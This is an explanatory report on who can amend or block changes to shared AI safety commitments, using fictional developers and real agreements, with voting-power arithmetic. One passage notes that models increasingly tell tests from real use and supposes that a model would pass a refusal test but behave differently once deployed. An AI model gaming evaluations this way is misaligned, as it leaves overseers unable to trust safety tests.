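# Consensus rules and blocking power in amending shared AI safety commitments

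## What does it mean to amend a shared safety commitment?

A shared AI safety commitment is a safety undertaking whose text several AI developers have in common. It differs from a company's own safety policy, which that company writes and can change alone. The most important signers are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More recently, ten AI companies and six governments have backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 that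 several leading developers had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles".

To amend a shared safety commitment is to change its text or standards, whether to tighten or loosen them. Once rivals share a text, it matters a good deal who has to agree to a change and who can block one.

### Amending, revising and leaving

Six fictional frontier developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar, Damson, Elm and Fir, have signed a one-page commitment. Before its staff use a new model in their own work, each developer must run an agreed test of 500 single prompts that ask for dangerous help, and the model must refuse at least 480. Alder now proposes a stricter test, in which a human tester spends two weeks holding long conversations with the model, giving it software tools and trying to get it to provide dangerous help. Birch, Cedar, Damson and Elm like the idea. Fir, the smallest, does not, because two weeks is a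 long delay for a company trying to catch up, but it would rather not oppose a safety test in public.

If Alder's proposed amendment succeeds, the common text changes and all six have to run the longer test. Cedar could write the longer test into its own policy now, without anyone's agreement, but that would bind only Cedar, and the common text would still require 500 prompts. Fir could leave, which would release Fir and keep the text unchanged for the remaining five.

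People easily mix these acts up because they can look alike from outside. Suppose that next spring Fir stops running the 500 prompts. The six may have amended the text, Fir may have left, or Fir may have revised its own policy while remaining a member. The last would be a breach, since a company's policy can add to the common text or fill its gaps but cannot subtract from it. A newspaper could report any of the three as Fir "dropping its safety commitment", though only the amendment needed anyone else's consent.

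The Seoul commitments draw this line much less sharply than the invented text does. Signers promise certain outcomes, but their approaches to those outcomes, set out in eight paragraphs, "may evolve in the future", provided that each company publicly explains the change and its reasons. So a signer can revise a great deal alone, though exactly how much is unclear. One of the eight paragraphs contains the promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risks within the company's limits, and on a generous reading even that promise is an approach that may evolve. The commitments have no clause on amending or leaving them. Companies routinely revise their own policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025.

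Older agreements also have alternatives to amendment. In *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, Naidu (2026) considers which legal route each proposal for reforming the World Trade Organization (WTO) would need: an amendment, an authoritative interpretation of existing words, a waiver, new rules of procedure, or an arrangement outside the agreement. The six developers could use most of these. They might interpret "staff" to include the automated agents that a developer runs on its own code, or grant Fir a six-month waiver. Alder and its four supporters could also sign a separate text and leave Fir with the old one.

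These routes usually have different voting rules, and members who lack the votes for an amendment will be tempted to call it something else. At the WTO, three-fourths of the members can adopt an interpretation, but a change to the consensus rule itself takes effect only when every member has accepted it. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* therefore rules out any interpretation that would undermine its provisions on amendment. Without such a clause, five of the six developers could "interpret" staff to mean teams of more than 200 people, which would exempt many of the cases the test was meant to cover.

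### What happens when a member stays silent

The six meet, and Alder puts the longer test to a decision. Five developers vote in favour. Fir says nothing.

Under unanimity, every member must vote in favour, so the amendment fails because it has only five of the six votes it needs. Fir has blocked it by staying silent, without voting no or giving a reason. Under consensus, a change passes if no member formally objects, so the same silence lets the amendment through. According to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the chair asks whether there is consensus and declares the matter decided if nobody formally objects.

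Fir could have stopped the change under either rule. Unanimity and consensus both give every member a veto, the ability to stop a change alone. The rules differ in what a member risks by using it. Under consensus, Fir has to object aloud in front of five competitors, who may later tell a journalist which company refused a stricter safety test. How much this deters Fir depends on whether anyone outside the room learns of the objection and whether Fir's customers and regulators care.

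Staying silent also has a drawback, because a member can let an amendment pass without agreeing with it. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) point out in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that a state which joins a consensus may keep substantive reservations about the text. Some states also "dissociate" themselves from particular paragraphs, meaning that they do not consider those paragraphs binding on them. If Fir dissociated itself from the longer test, all six would have adopted the test but only five would run it. An agreement can also allow this openly through an opt-out, which gives a member the right to stay in the agreement without accepting a particular amendment as binding.

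A rule's label is not a reliable guide to how it works. Some decisions of the EU's member governments require unanimity, but the Council of the EU explains that an abstention does not block them. The treaty article on EUR-Lex applies this to members who are present or represented. If Fir's silence counted as an abstention, the longer test would pass under the EU's version of unanimity. Under the WTO's definition of consensus, only objections from members present at the meeting count, so an absent member cannot veto a decision.

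Standards bodies use "consensus" even more loosely. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) defines it as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition comes from a guide by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, and a note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". Under that definition, Fir could formally object and still lose if the others judged that it was not an important part of those interests or that its opposition was not sustained. This ambiguity could matter soon, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a safety standards body of their own and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). If its charter promised decisions "by consensus", each company might or might not have a veto, depending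 on how the term was defined.

### Rules that need fewer than all the votes

The six might let a change pass without everyone's agreement. An approval threshold is the number or share of votes that a change needs. This report uses the full phrase because "threshold" alone, in AI safety and in the Seoul commitments, usually means a level of capability or risk. With an approval threshold of five out of six, Fir cannot stop the longer test alone. Fir and Elm could stop it together as a blocking coalition, which is a group of members whose joint refusal stops a change. The EU treaty's term is "blocking minority". With an approval threshold of four, a blocking coalition needs three members.

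A double majority requires separate majorities in two groups of members, such as at least two of the three largest developers and at least two of the three smallest. Members can also hold unequal numbers of votes, in which case a power index measures how often each member's vote decides the outcome under a given rule. Blocking power is a broader term for a member's ability to stop changes, alone or with others, by vote or by other means. A company that never votes against an amendment may still have a lot of blocking power if the amendment cannot go ahead without its technical work.

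An approval threshold does not settle whom the amendment binds, either. At the WTO, most amendments that alter members' rights and obligations take effect once two-thirds of the members have accepted them, but only for the members that have accepted. Each remaining member is bound when it accepts. Under that rule, four of the six developers could adopt the longer test for themselves while Elm and Fir kept using the 500 prompts. The WTO agreement also allows three-fourths of the members, which would be five of the six developers, to apply a stricter rule to a particular amendment. A member that does not accept the amendment in time is then free to withdraw, or may stay only with the consent of the WTO's ministerial conference.

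Whatever the rule, something applies if the members agree on no change, and that is the fallback. Usually it is the existing text. The six go on running 500 prompts, which is exactly what Fir wants, so Fir loses nothing by refusing. Now suppose that the text expires every December unless the members agree on a successor. Refusal could then leave Fir's larger rivals free of any commitment, and Fir has to ask whether it prefers that to a two-week delay. The fallback might also be a preset default, such as the most recent test from a named outside laboratory. The same veto is worth a different amount to Fir in each of these cases, although the voting rule has not changed. (Naidu uses "fallback" for the vote that WTO members may hold when consensus fails, which is a procedure. The fallback in a bargain is an outcome.)

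### Why the text has to change, and why that is a risk

A commitment that names particular tests for AI models probably cannot go for decades without amendment, as many agreements can, because the tests go out of date within months. So do capability levels, which describe what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards apply. The invented test of 500 prompts already has a known weakness. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper, published by Anthropic on 13 November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model can answer the first question properly but give harmful information later, after a user has gradually changed the context.

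Bengio and colleagues give two further reasons. First, models change quickly. In their February 2026 account, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Second, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In the case of the six developers, a model that recognises the 500 prompts as a test might refuse every one of them but behave differently once staff put it to work, and all six companies would then be complying in full with a text that no longer had any effect.

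How badly a commitment needs amendment depends on how detailed it is. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own risk limits and methods, so new science does not make the wording obsolete in the same way. Signers can also settle details afterwards. The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety have since committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But a general text lasts longer because it commits companies to less. If each company chooses its own test, Fir can choose an easy one, and the others have no shared wording to cite when they object.

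Easy amendment is also risky, because a rule that lets four developers tighten the text will generally let four developers loosen it. Suppose that a year later the race is closer, and Birch, Cedar, Damson and Elm propose to skip the test for any model they do not intend to sell. With an approval threshold of four, they succeed. Under unanimity or consensus, Alder could have stopped them with the same veto that let Fir stop the longer test. Members could also honestly disagree about whether an amendment tightens the text, for example if a new test were stricter about cyberattacks but laxer about biological weapons.

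*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) reports software experiments on parties that share one decision rule. Majority voting passed an edit that harmed one party, while unanimity let a mistaken party block the correct fix. These are simulations, not records of how companies behave, but they show that both failures can arise without anyone designing the case to produce a deadlock.

A developer with a veto can join a shared commitment knowing that its rivals cannot later rewrite the terms against it. But each additional veto makes the commitment harder to amend, because one more company can block a change.

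The WTO, where each of 166 members has a veto, illustrates both the benefits and the risks of requiring consensus. In *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, Van den Bossche (2025) argues that consensus lets every member protect its vital interests and makes compliance more likely, since a minority is unlikely to obey a majority decision that damages it. He also describes how India, in 2024, refused to let 126 members add an investment agreement to the WTO's rules, although the agreement would have placed no obligation on India. By his account, India wanted older negotiations finished first. Six companies ought to find agreement easier than 166 governments do. But the companies compete in the same market, and a test that delays one of them for two weeks helps the rest, so a developer in Fir's position would have a direct reason to object that India lacked.

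## Who can change the agreements frontier developers have signed?

Frontier developers have signed several shared commitments since 2023, but it is hard to find one with a rule for how its signers may change it. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 have none, and press accounts of the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 do not mention one.

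Without such a rule, it is unclear what a veto would be. A company's rivals cannot add to its commitments by voting, unless the company agreed beforehand to abide by their vote. If the six invented developers had signed their one-page text without one, Fir could refuse the two-week test and take on no new obligation, but it could not stop the other five from signing a second page that committed them to the test. In practice, governments and companies have similarly kept adding new texts with different signers, and have apparently left the wording of the old ones unchanged.

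### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and a second group followed in September. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight commitments, including promises to have testers attack models to find dangerous behaviour, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training), and to report what each important new model can and cannot do. The document provides no penalty for a breach, no vote, and no procedure for amending the text or leaving.

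The agreement has a clause on how long the commitments last, which says that companies intend them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". A legislature could therefore end them, and the signers have no formal role in that decision. The clause doesn't specify which government's regulations count, or who decides whether they cover substantially the same issues. A company that wanted to leave could cite a state or European law, and one that wanted the commitments to continue could reply that only a federal law counts. Because the clause states only an intention, a signer that stopped early could also claim that it had changed its mind.

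The threshold for which models are covered changes without any amendment as a company's best model improves. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models that are more powerful overall than the company's current best model. Suppose Alder's best model scores 90 on some measure of general ability and Fir's scores 60. Such a commitment would cover a new Fir model that scores 65 but not a new Alder model that scores 85, even though the Alder model is much more capable.

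The Seoul commitments, by contrast, apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so Fir's new model would probably fall outside them. A signer could therefore lose most of its duties by falling behind, without announcing that it was leaving.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments listed sixteen signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. They include Chinese, Korean, Emirati and French organisations, whose commercial positions and home governments differ a good deal. If the text had required unanimity for amendments, any signer could have blocked one.

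The Seoul text lets each signer change its own approach if it publicly explains why, but names nobody to check that the signer publishes the explanation or that its reasons are good.

Outside events can also change the Seoul signers' duties without a vote by the signers or a change to the text. Signers commit to consider emerging best practice and international standards, and their risk limits should align with relevant international agreements their home governments have joined. If France joined a treaty against some use of AI and the United States did not, then under the same text Mistral's limits ought to reflect the treaty, but Meta's would not have to.

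The signers had only one task with a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework before the AI summit in France, held in February 2025. Their other undertakings have no end date, so the commitments have presumably not lapsed. However, the text does not schedule any occasion for the signers to revise them together.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the EU code

The White House commitments also included a promise to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. This industry non-profit identifies best practices for safety and security and supports the development of standards. Its member companies fund it through fees. The Forum says an executive director leads it and an operating board of member-company representatives oversees it.

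In the announcement of the Frontier Model Forum's launch, the founders promised a charter, governance arrangements and an executive board. The Forum's description of its governance does not include a voting rule for the board. A simple majority rule would let the board recommend a practice that one of its companies opposes, while a consensus rule would let any company on the board block the recommendation. Under either rule, competing companies oversee the work, and a recommended practice does not in itself bind anyone.

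The Forum does publish the definition of a frontier model that it uses for membership. The model must be general-purpose, and it must outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. If Fir releases a general-purpose model in December 2026 that outperforms everything in wide use since December 2025 or earlier, that model meets the definition, even if Alder, Birch and Cedar all released better ones that summer. If Fir releases nothing more, it will have no qualifying model by December 2027, because the summer releases will have been in wide use for more than twelve months.

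The Forum chose a definition wider than the current state of the art to bring in more companies that could contribute. A wide definition has a drawback if the board works by consensus, since each new seat might come with a veto. The Forum's description does not cover whether a company that falls behind loses its seat, which would matter a lot to a member that expected to be outpaced.

A public body maintains the text of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU published the code in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with its AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act are law. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

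Article 56 of the Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for encouraging and facilitating the review and adaptation of such codes. It gives the signers no vote. A developer can argue against a new version during drafting and can refuse to sign the result, but if it refuses, it has to show that it complies with the law in some other way. Refusing would be harder for a developer in Fir's position here than under a purely voluntary text.

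### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Every company except Nvidia had also signed at Seoul. Under the two-page accord, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls on those models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

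Under the accord, the six will also meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. Infosecurity Magazine does not mention a voting rule for these meetings or a clause on amending or leaving the accord.

These meetings may matter more than an amendment clause would. "Internal controls" could mean a single weekly check or round-the-clock monitoring of every model in training, and whoever settles the meaning decides most of what the accord requires. At an early meeting on 3 December, administration officials and representatives of the six companies discussed how to carry out the accord (CNA lists SpaceX, although Musk had signed for xAI). According to a White House statement reported by CNA, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then a process for putting internal controls in place, including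 controls that stop models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. The companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance.

None of this seems to have required a change to the accord, since the milestones concern its implementation. But a duty to hire an auditor by December 31 is much more demanding than an undated recommendation to have one. How the participants arrived at the dates is not public. One company may have objected to an earlier deadline and won a later one for everybody. In the White House statement, the companies "committed" to the internal standards due in January but only "will aim to" hold the board meeting. The difference could reflect a compromise or just loose drafting. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share their minimum internal standards or each write its own, in which case they will have no common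 standard to amend.

The Paris call of November 2026 shows how a new text can proceed without companies that did not want to sign. Ten companies back it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, as do six governments, those of Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. BetaKit reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China have not signed. The companies that signed agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down systems when things go wrong, and develop and follow common technical standards.

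If the promoters had proposed these duties as an amendment to the Seoul commitments, under a unanimity rule, either Google or Meta could have blocked it alone. Neither company could block the separate call that the promoters wrote instead. But the call has narrower coverage, since two of the largest developers have no duties under it. BetaKit reports that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how effective they can be without the two leading AI nations. The call remains open, so a company that refused in November can still endorse it.

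The Dumfries House Principles, launched on 4 December at Buckingham Palace, are less demanding. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes them as industry-backed guidelines that are not designed to shape a future regulatory system, and quotes one under which developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The article does not describe a procedure for changing them. A company would have little reason to fight over amending such general wording, because it can already interpret "proportionate" to suit itself.

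### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could settle details that existing agreements leave open. The best evidence for the project is OpenAI's statement on 15 September 2026 that it was working on such a body with the other two, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who called in July for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself.

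The name "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" and most of the details about it come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) repeats them but notes that The Next Web had not verified the report. In coverage from September and October, the authority was still a plan, with a working group but no announced charter.

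The authority would set guidelines for reporting safety incidents, support outside organisations that test models before release, and set qualifications for independent auditors. It would also define how AI companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which summarises The Information. That would give it the power to interpret the commitments. For example, the White House accord calls for an independent external auditor. If the authority decided that a firm which also sells consulting to a developer still counts as independent, it would loosen the accord for every company that follows its guidance, without anyone amending it. The WTO's members have a clause against using interpretation this way, but it is unknown whether the authority's founders will write one.

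The reports also give no voting rule, no allocation of board seats and no procedure for admitting other companies. Each of the three founders would have a veto if decisions required unanimity, but none would if two votes were enough. If admitting a new member also required unanimity, a single founder could keep a rival out.

The working group has reportedly considered Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg for the chair. A chair from outside the three companies might make the authority look more independent, but would change little if the founders kept the votes. Stan adds that the authority's enforcement powers had not been set out. Inc. Russia, again relying on The Information, wrote in October that the three companies had not agreed on key questions.

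Companies outside the group have objected to it. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but questioned who would write them, who could take part and whose interests they would serve. Cohere signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris call, so it does not reject shared commitments as such. Inc. Russia reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also oppose regulation of this kind because they think it would mainly protect today's leaders from competition.

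The opposition of Meta and Nvidia may have affected the government's involvement in the plan. Asianet Newsable reports that the founders at first wanted federal oversight, and that the White House told them to find industry consensus before the government became involved. The report does not define consensus. If it meant that no major company objected, Zuckerberg or Huang could have kept the government out of a body to which neither belonged, a veto that no charter would have given them. But the reported reason for the failure was that a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration, and it is not known whether the companies' objections contributed to that.

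### The talks on pacing

The same companies have also been discussing "pacing", a more ambitious idea than standards for tests. It means slowing the rate at which developers improve their models so that safety work can keep up. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, Anthropic and its rivals would each give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination among developers are legally difficult and need government support.

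Talks on a common body had begun before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On the day of the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to Oreskovic that a coordinated plan might be coming soon (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. The article names competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from Trump as obstacles to companies addressing safety together.

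In October, Altman outlined to OpenAI's staff three ways control over advanced AI might develop. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes them as proposals the industry has discussed, and expresses doubt that all the frontier developers will easily agree. Inc. Russia gives details of all three. In the first, an international agency like the one for atomic energy would inspect AI systems and audit their developers. In the second, the large developers would merge into one organisation or work under its umbrella, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. In the third, which Altman reportedly mentioned for completeness, a single developer would grow so rich through self-improving AI that it could cut the others off from computing power.

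Different people would decide in each scenario. An agency of states would depend on cooperation between governments, including China's. Developers inside one organisation would be subject to its internal rules, whatever those were. In the third scenario, nobody else has a say. According to the same account, Altman also complained that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI development and almost no workable ones.

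On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would change as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability level. OpenAI accepts that interpreting such standards will take "some degree of judgment".

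A limit that is meant to evolve needs an amendment rule more than most commitments do, because someone has to decide when confidence in safety has grown enough to raise it. If all the developers must agree, the most cautious one can keep the limit where it is. If a majority is enough, companies that want to move faster can raise it over the others' objections. OpenAI's essay proposes neither rule. It also does not specify where the first limit should lie, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes.

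Choosing a measure is also difficult. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. According to Diario TI, OpenAI calculates its own figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Developers could therefore agree on a limit and still dispute whether anyone had reached it. A company that disliked the limit might find it easier to contest the measurement than to oppose the limit in public.

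A few hours before OpenAI's essay appeared, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Both plans require better safeguards at higher levels of capability. The main difference, in Diario TI's reading, is that OpenAI would leave the decision to an agreement among developers, while Anthropic would leave it to the law. Since the companies disagree about who should decide, a vote among them would be an awkward way to settle the matter. By the start of December, the talks had produced essays and statements but, as far as is publicly known, no text on pacing to sign or amend.

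### Changing policy alone

Each developer can change its own conduct without a rival's vote, and some have done so even when it delayed their own work. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else and has since begun working with them. Altman called the step a great idea and said OpenAI would follow. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

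Amodei's theory is that such steps might spread through what he calls a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose it for that reason, and competitors adopt the practice to keep attracting people. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know why they chose Anthropic. OpenAI's promise on evaluators fits the theory, but a promise made within days of a rival's widely read essay is not strong evidence of a lasting practice. The theory also seems more plausible for giving evaluators desks and access badges than for long delays in training, because a delay gives competitors time to get ahead. Amodei accepts that competition can also drive a race to the bottom.

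OpenAI's essay is less positive about acting alone. The company complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards, and says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Inc. Russia, Altman told staff in October that OpenAI must not lose ground to its rivals now. A company in that position may be willing to pause once but much less willing to pause again.

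A developer acting alone can also make changes that the other signers would dislike. It can rewrite its own safety policy whenever it chooses, as Anthropic did in February 2026. If Fir were bound only by a text like the Seoul commitments, it could replace its tests with easier ones and publicly cite efficiency as the reason. Alder could criticise that explanation but would have no vote on the change.

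The table sets out who can change each agreement and who, if anyone, could block a change alone.

| Agreement or body | How the text or standards can change | Who could block a change alone |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No amendment rule; companies intend them to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues | Nobody has a formal veto; each company can refuse new duties for itself |
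| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No amendment rule; each signer may change its own approach if it publishes its reasons | Nobody has a formal veto; each company can refuse new duties for itself |
| Frontier Model Forum | A board of member representatives oversees its work; its governance description includes no voting rule | Depends on the board's voting rule |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office facilitates review; Article 56 provides for no vote among signers | No signer, though a company can decline to sign |
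| White House accord, 2026 | No amendment rule reported; signers meet regularly to establish standards | Not reported |
| Paris call, 2026 | No amendment rule reported; open to new endorsements | Not reported |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | No amendment rule reported | Not reported |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | No voting rule reported | Each founder, if the three choose unanimity or consensus |
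| Pacing talks, autumn 2026 | No signed text known | No text to amend; each developer can decline to join |

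## How do voting rules create vetoes and unequal influence?

The voting rule for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will determine who can block a change. Its drafters may create or remove a veto without meaning to, because a small difference in the numbers can do either. The arithmetic is the same whether the voters are companies, states or shareholders, but much less is known about how AI developers would vote.

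### How many refusals block a change

Suppose a group has n members with one vote each, and a change needs q votes to pass. The change fails if fewer than q members vote for it, so the smallest blocking coalition has n − q + 1 members. With six developers and an approval threshold of five, any two developers can block a change (6 − 5 + 1 = 2).

The number of votes needed to block a change is easy to miscount by one. *Part III* of a series on AI chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives this number as n − k when a change requires k of n votes. Under a five-of-six rule, that formula gives one vote, but one refusal still leaves the five votes needed to pass the change, so blocking takes two. A drafter who made the same mistake might think that a charter gave Fir a veto when it did not.

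A threshold's effect also depends on what it is a share of. Suppose the charter requires five-sixths of the votes cast. When all six developers vote, Fir cannot block a change alone. If two of the others miss the meeting, five-sixths of four votes is 3⅓, so a change needs all four votes and Fir can veto it. A charter that requires five votes avoids this, but that number becomes a smaller share of the votes as membership grows. If six more companies join, five of the twelve could rewrite the text for the other seven.

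### Unequal votes

Members can also have different numbers of votes, as they do at the International Monetary Fund. A member then has a veto if the others together have fewer than the q votes needed to pass a decision.

In a hypothetical group of three, Alder has 50 votes, Birch has 49 and Cedar has 1, and a change needs 51. Alder has a veto because Birch and Cedar together have only 50. Alder cannot pass a change alone, but the support of either Birch or Cedar is enough. Birch's 49 votes therefore give it the same influence as Cedar's single vote.

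If Alder, Birch and Cedar hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, raising the approval threshold from 51 to 52 leaves Alder and Cedar together one vote short. Birch then has a veto as well as Alder, and Cedar's vote never affects the outcome. If the threshold stays at 51 but one vote moves from Alder to Cedar, the three hold 49, 49 and 2. Any two of them can then pass a change, so all three are equally powerful and nobody has a veto. Alder loses its veto by giving up 1% of the votes. A company negotiating over its share of the votes would do better to list which combinations of members can pass a change.

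### Counting decisive votes

Power indices do this counting systematically. In the Banzhaf index, a member has one swing for each combination of the other members' votes in which the change passes if that member votes yes and fails if that member votes no. The member's index is its share of all the members' swings. In the 50–49–1 example, Alder has three swings and the others have one each, so the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

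A member's swings also give the probability that its vote is decisive. In a group of six, the other five can vote in 32 ways, so a member with five swings has a 5/32 chance of being decisive if each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, call this probability the Banzhaf measure and use "index" for the member's share of all swings. They also point out that the statistician Lionel Penrose proposed essentially the same measure in 1946, before John Banzhaf published it in 1965.

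The Shapley–Shubik index, from 1954, considers every order in which members could join the supporters of a change one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival gives the change enough support to pass. A member's index is the share of orders in which that member is pivotal. For members with 50, 49 and 1 votes, the index is 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Now suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar founded the group of six, and Damson, Elm and Fir joined later. A change needs the votes of all three founders and at least one later member. The founders might present this as a concession, since they cannot change anything without at least one newcomer's vote.

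A change passes only when all three founders and at least one later member vote yes, which happens in seven of the 64 ways the six members can vote. Each founder is decisive in all seven cases, while each later member is decisive only in the one where no other later member votes yes. Counting each time a member is decisive as a swing gives 3 × 7 + 3 × 1 = 24 swings, so each founder has a Banzhaf index of 7/24, about 29%, and each later member has 1/24, about 4%.

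For the Shapley–Shubik index, Fir is pivotal only if all three founders come before it and both of the other later members come after it. The founders can be arranged in six ways and the other later members in two, so Fir is pivotal in 12 of the 720 possible orders, or 1/60. Damson and Elm also have 1/60 each. The founders split the remaining 57/60 equally, so each has 19/60, or about 32%.

So a founder is seven times as influential as a later member on one index and nineteen times on the other. Felsenthal and Machover argue that the Banzhaf index measures influence over an outcome that affects every member, however it voted, while the Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's expected share of a prize that the winning side divides. The Banzhaf figure seems the better guide here because an amended safety text binds Fir whether or not Fir voted for it. Shapley–Shubik would be more natural if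 the members were voting on which of them should receive a paid testing contract.

The table compares the founder rule with three rules that treat all six developers alike.

| What a change needs | Vote patterns that pass, out of 64 | Smallest group that can block | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six votes | 1 | Any one member | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
| Any five votes | 7 | Any two members | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
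| Any four votes | 22 | Any three members | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
| All three founders and one later member | 7 | Any one founder | 7/24 per founder, 1/24 per later member | 19/60 per founder, 1/60 per later member |

The founder rule and the five-of-six rule each pass an amendment under seven voting patterns, so if every vote were a coin toss, an amendment would be equally likely to pass under either. A founder could defend the founder rule on that basis, but Fir could object that its chance of being decisive is 1/32 under that rule, compared with 5/32 under five-of-six. Koenig and Braeuninger (1997) discuss both how easily a group can act and who has influence within it, in relation to the EU's member states.

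An index does not show whether a member has a veto. Fir's chance of being decisive is also 1/32 under unanimity, because its vote matters only when all five others are in favour. Yet under unanimity Fir can stop every change that would otherwise pass. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman split the measure into the proportion of passing patterns that a member could have stopped and the proportion of failing patterns that it could have rescued. Under the founder rule, a founder could have stopped all seven passing patterns and Fir only one. Under five of six, each member could have stopped five of seven. For a company worried about being outvoted, the proportion it can stop is more useful than either index.

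### What happens as the group grows

Suppose a change needs every developer's agreement, and each developer independently accepts a proposed change with probability 0.95. Six developers would all accept with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Twenty would all accept about 36% of the time. For twenty developers to reach 74%, each would have to accept about 98.5% of proposals.

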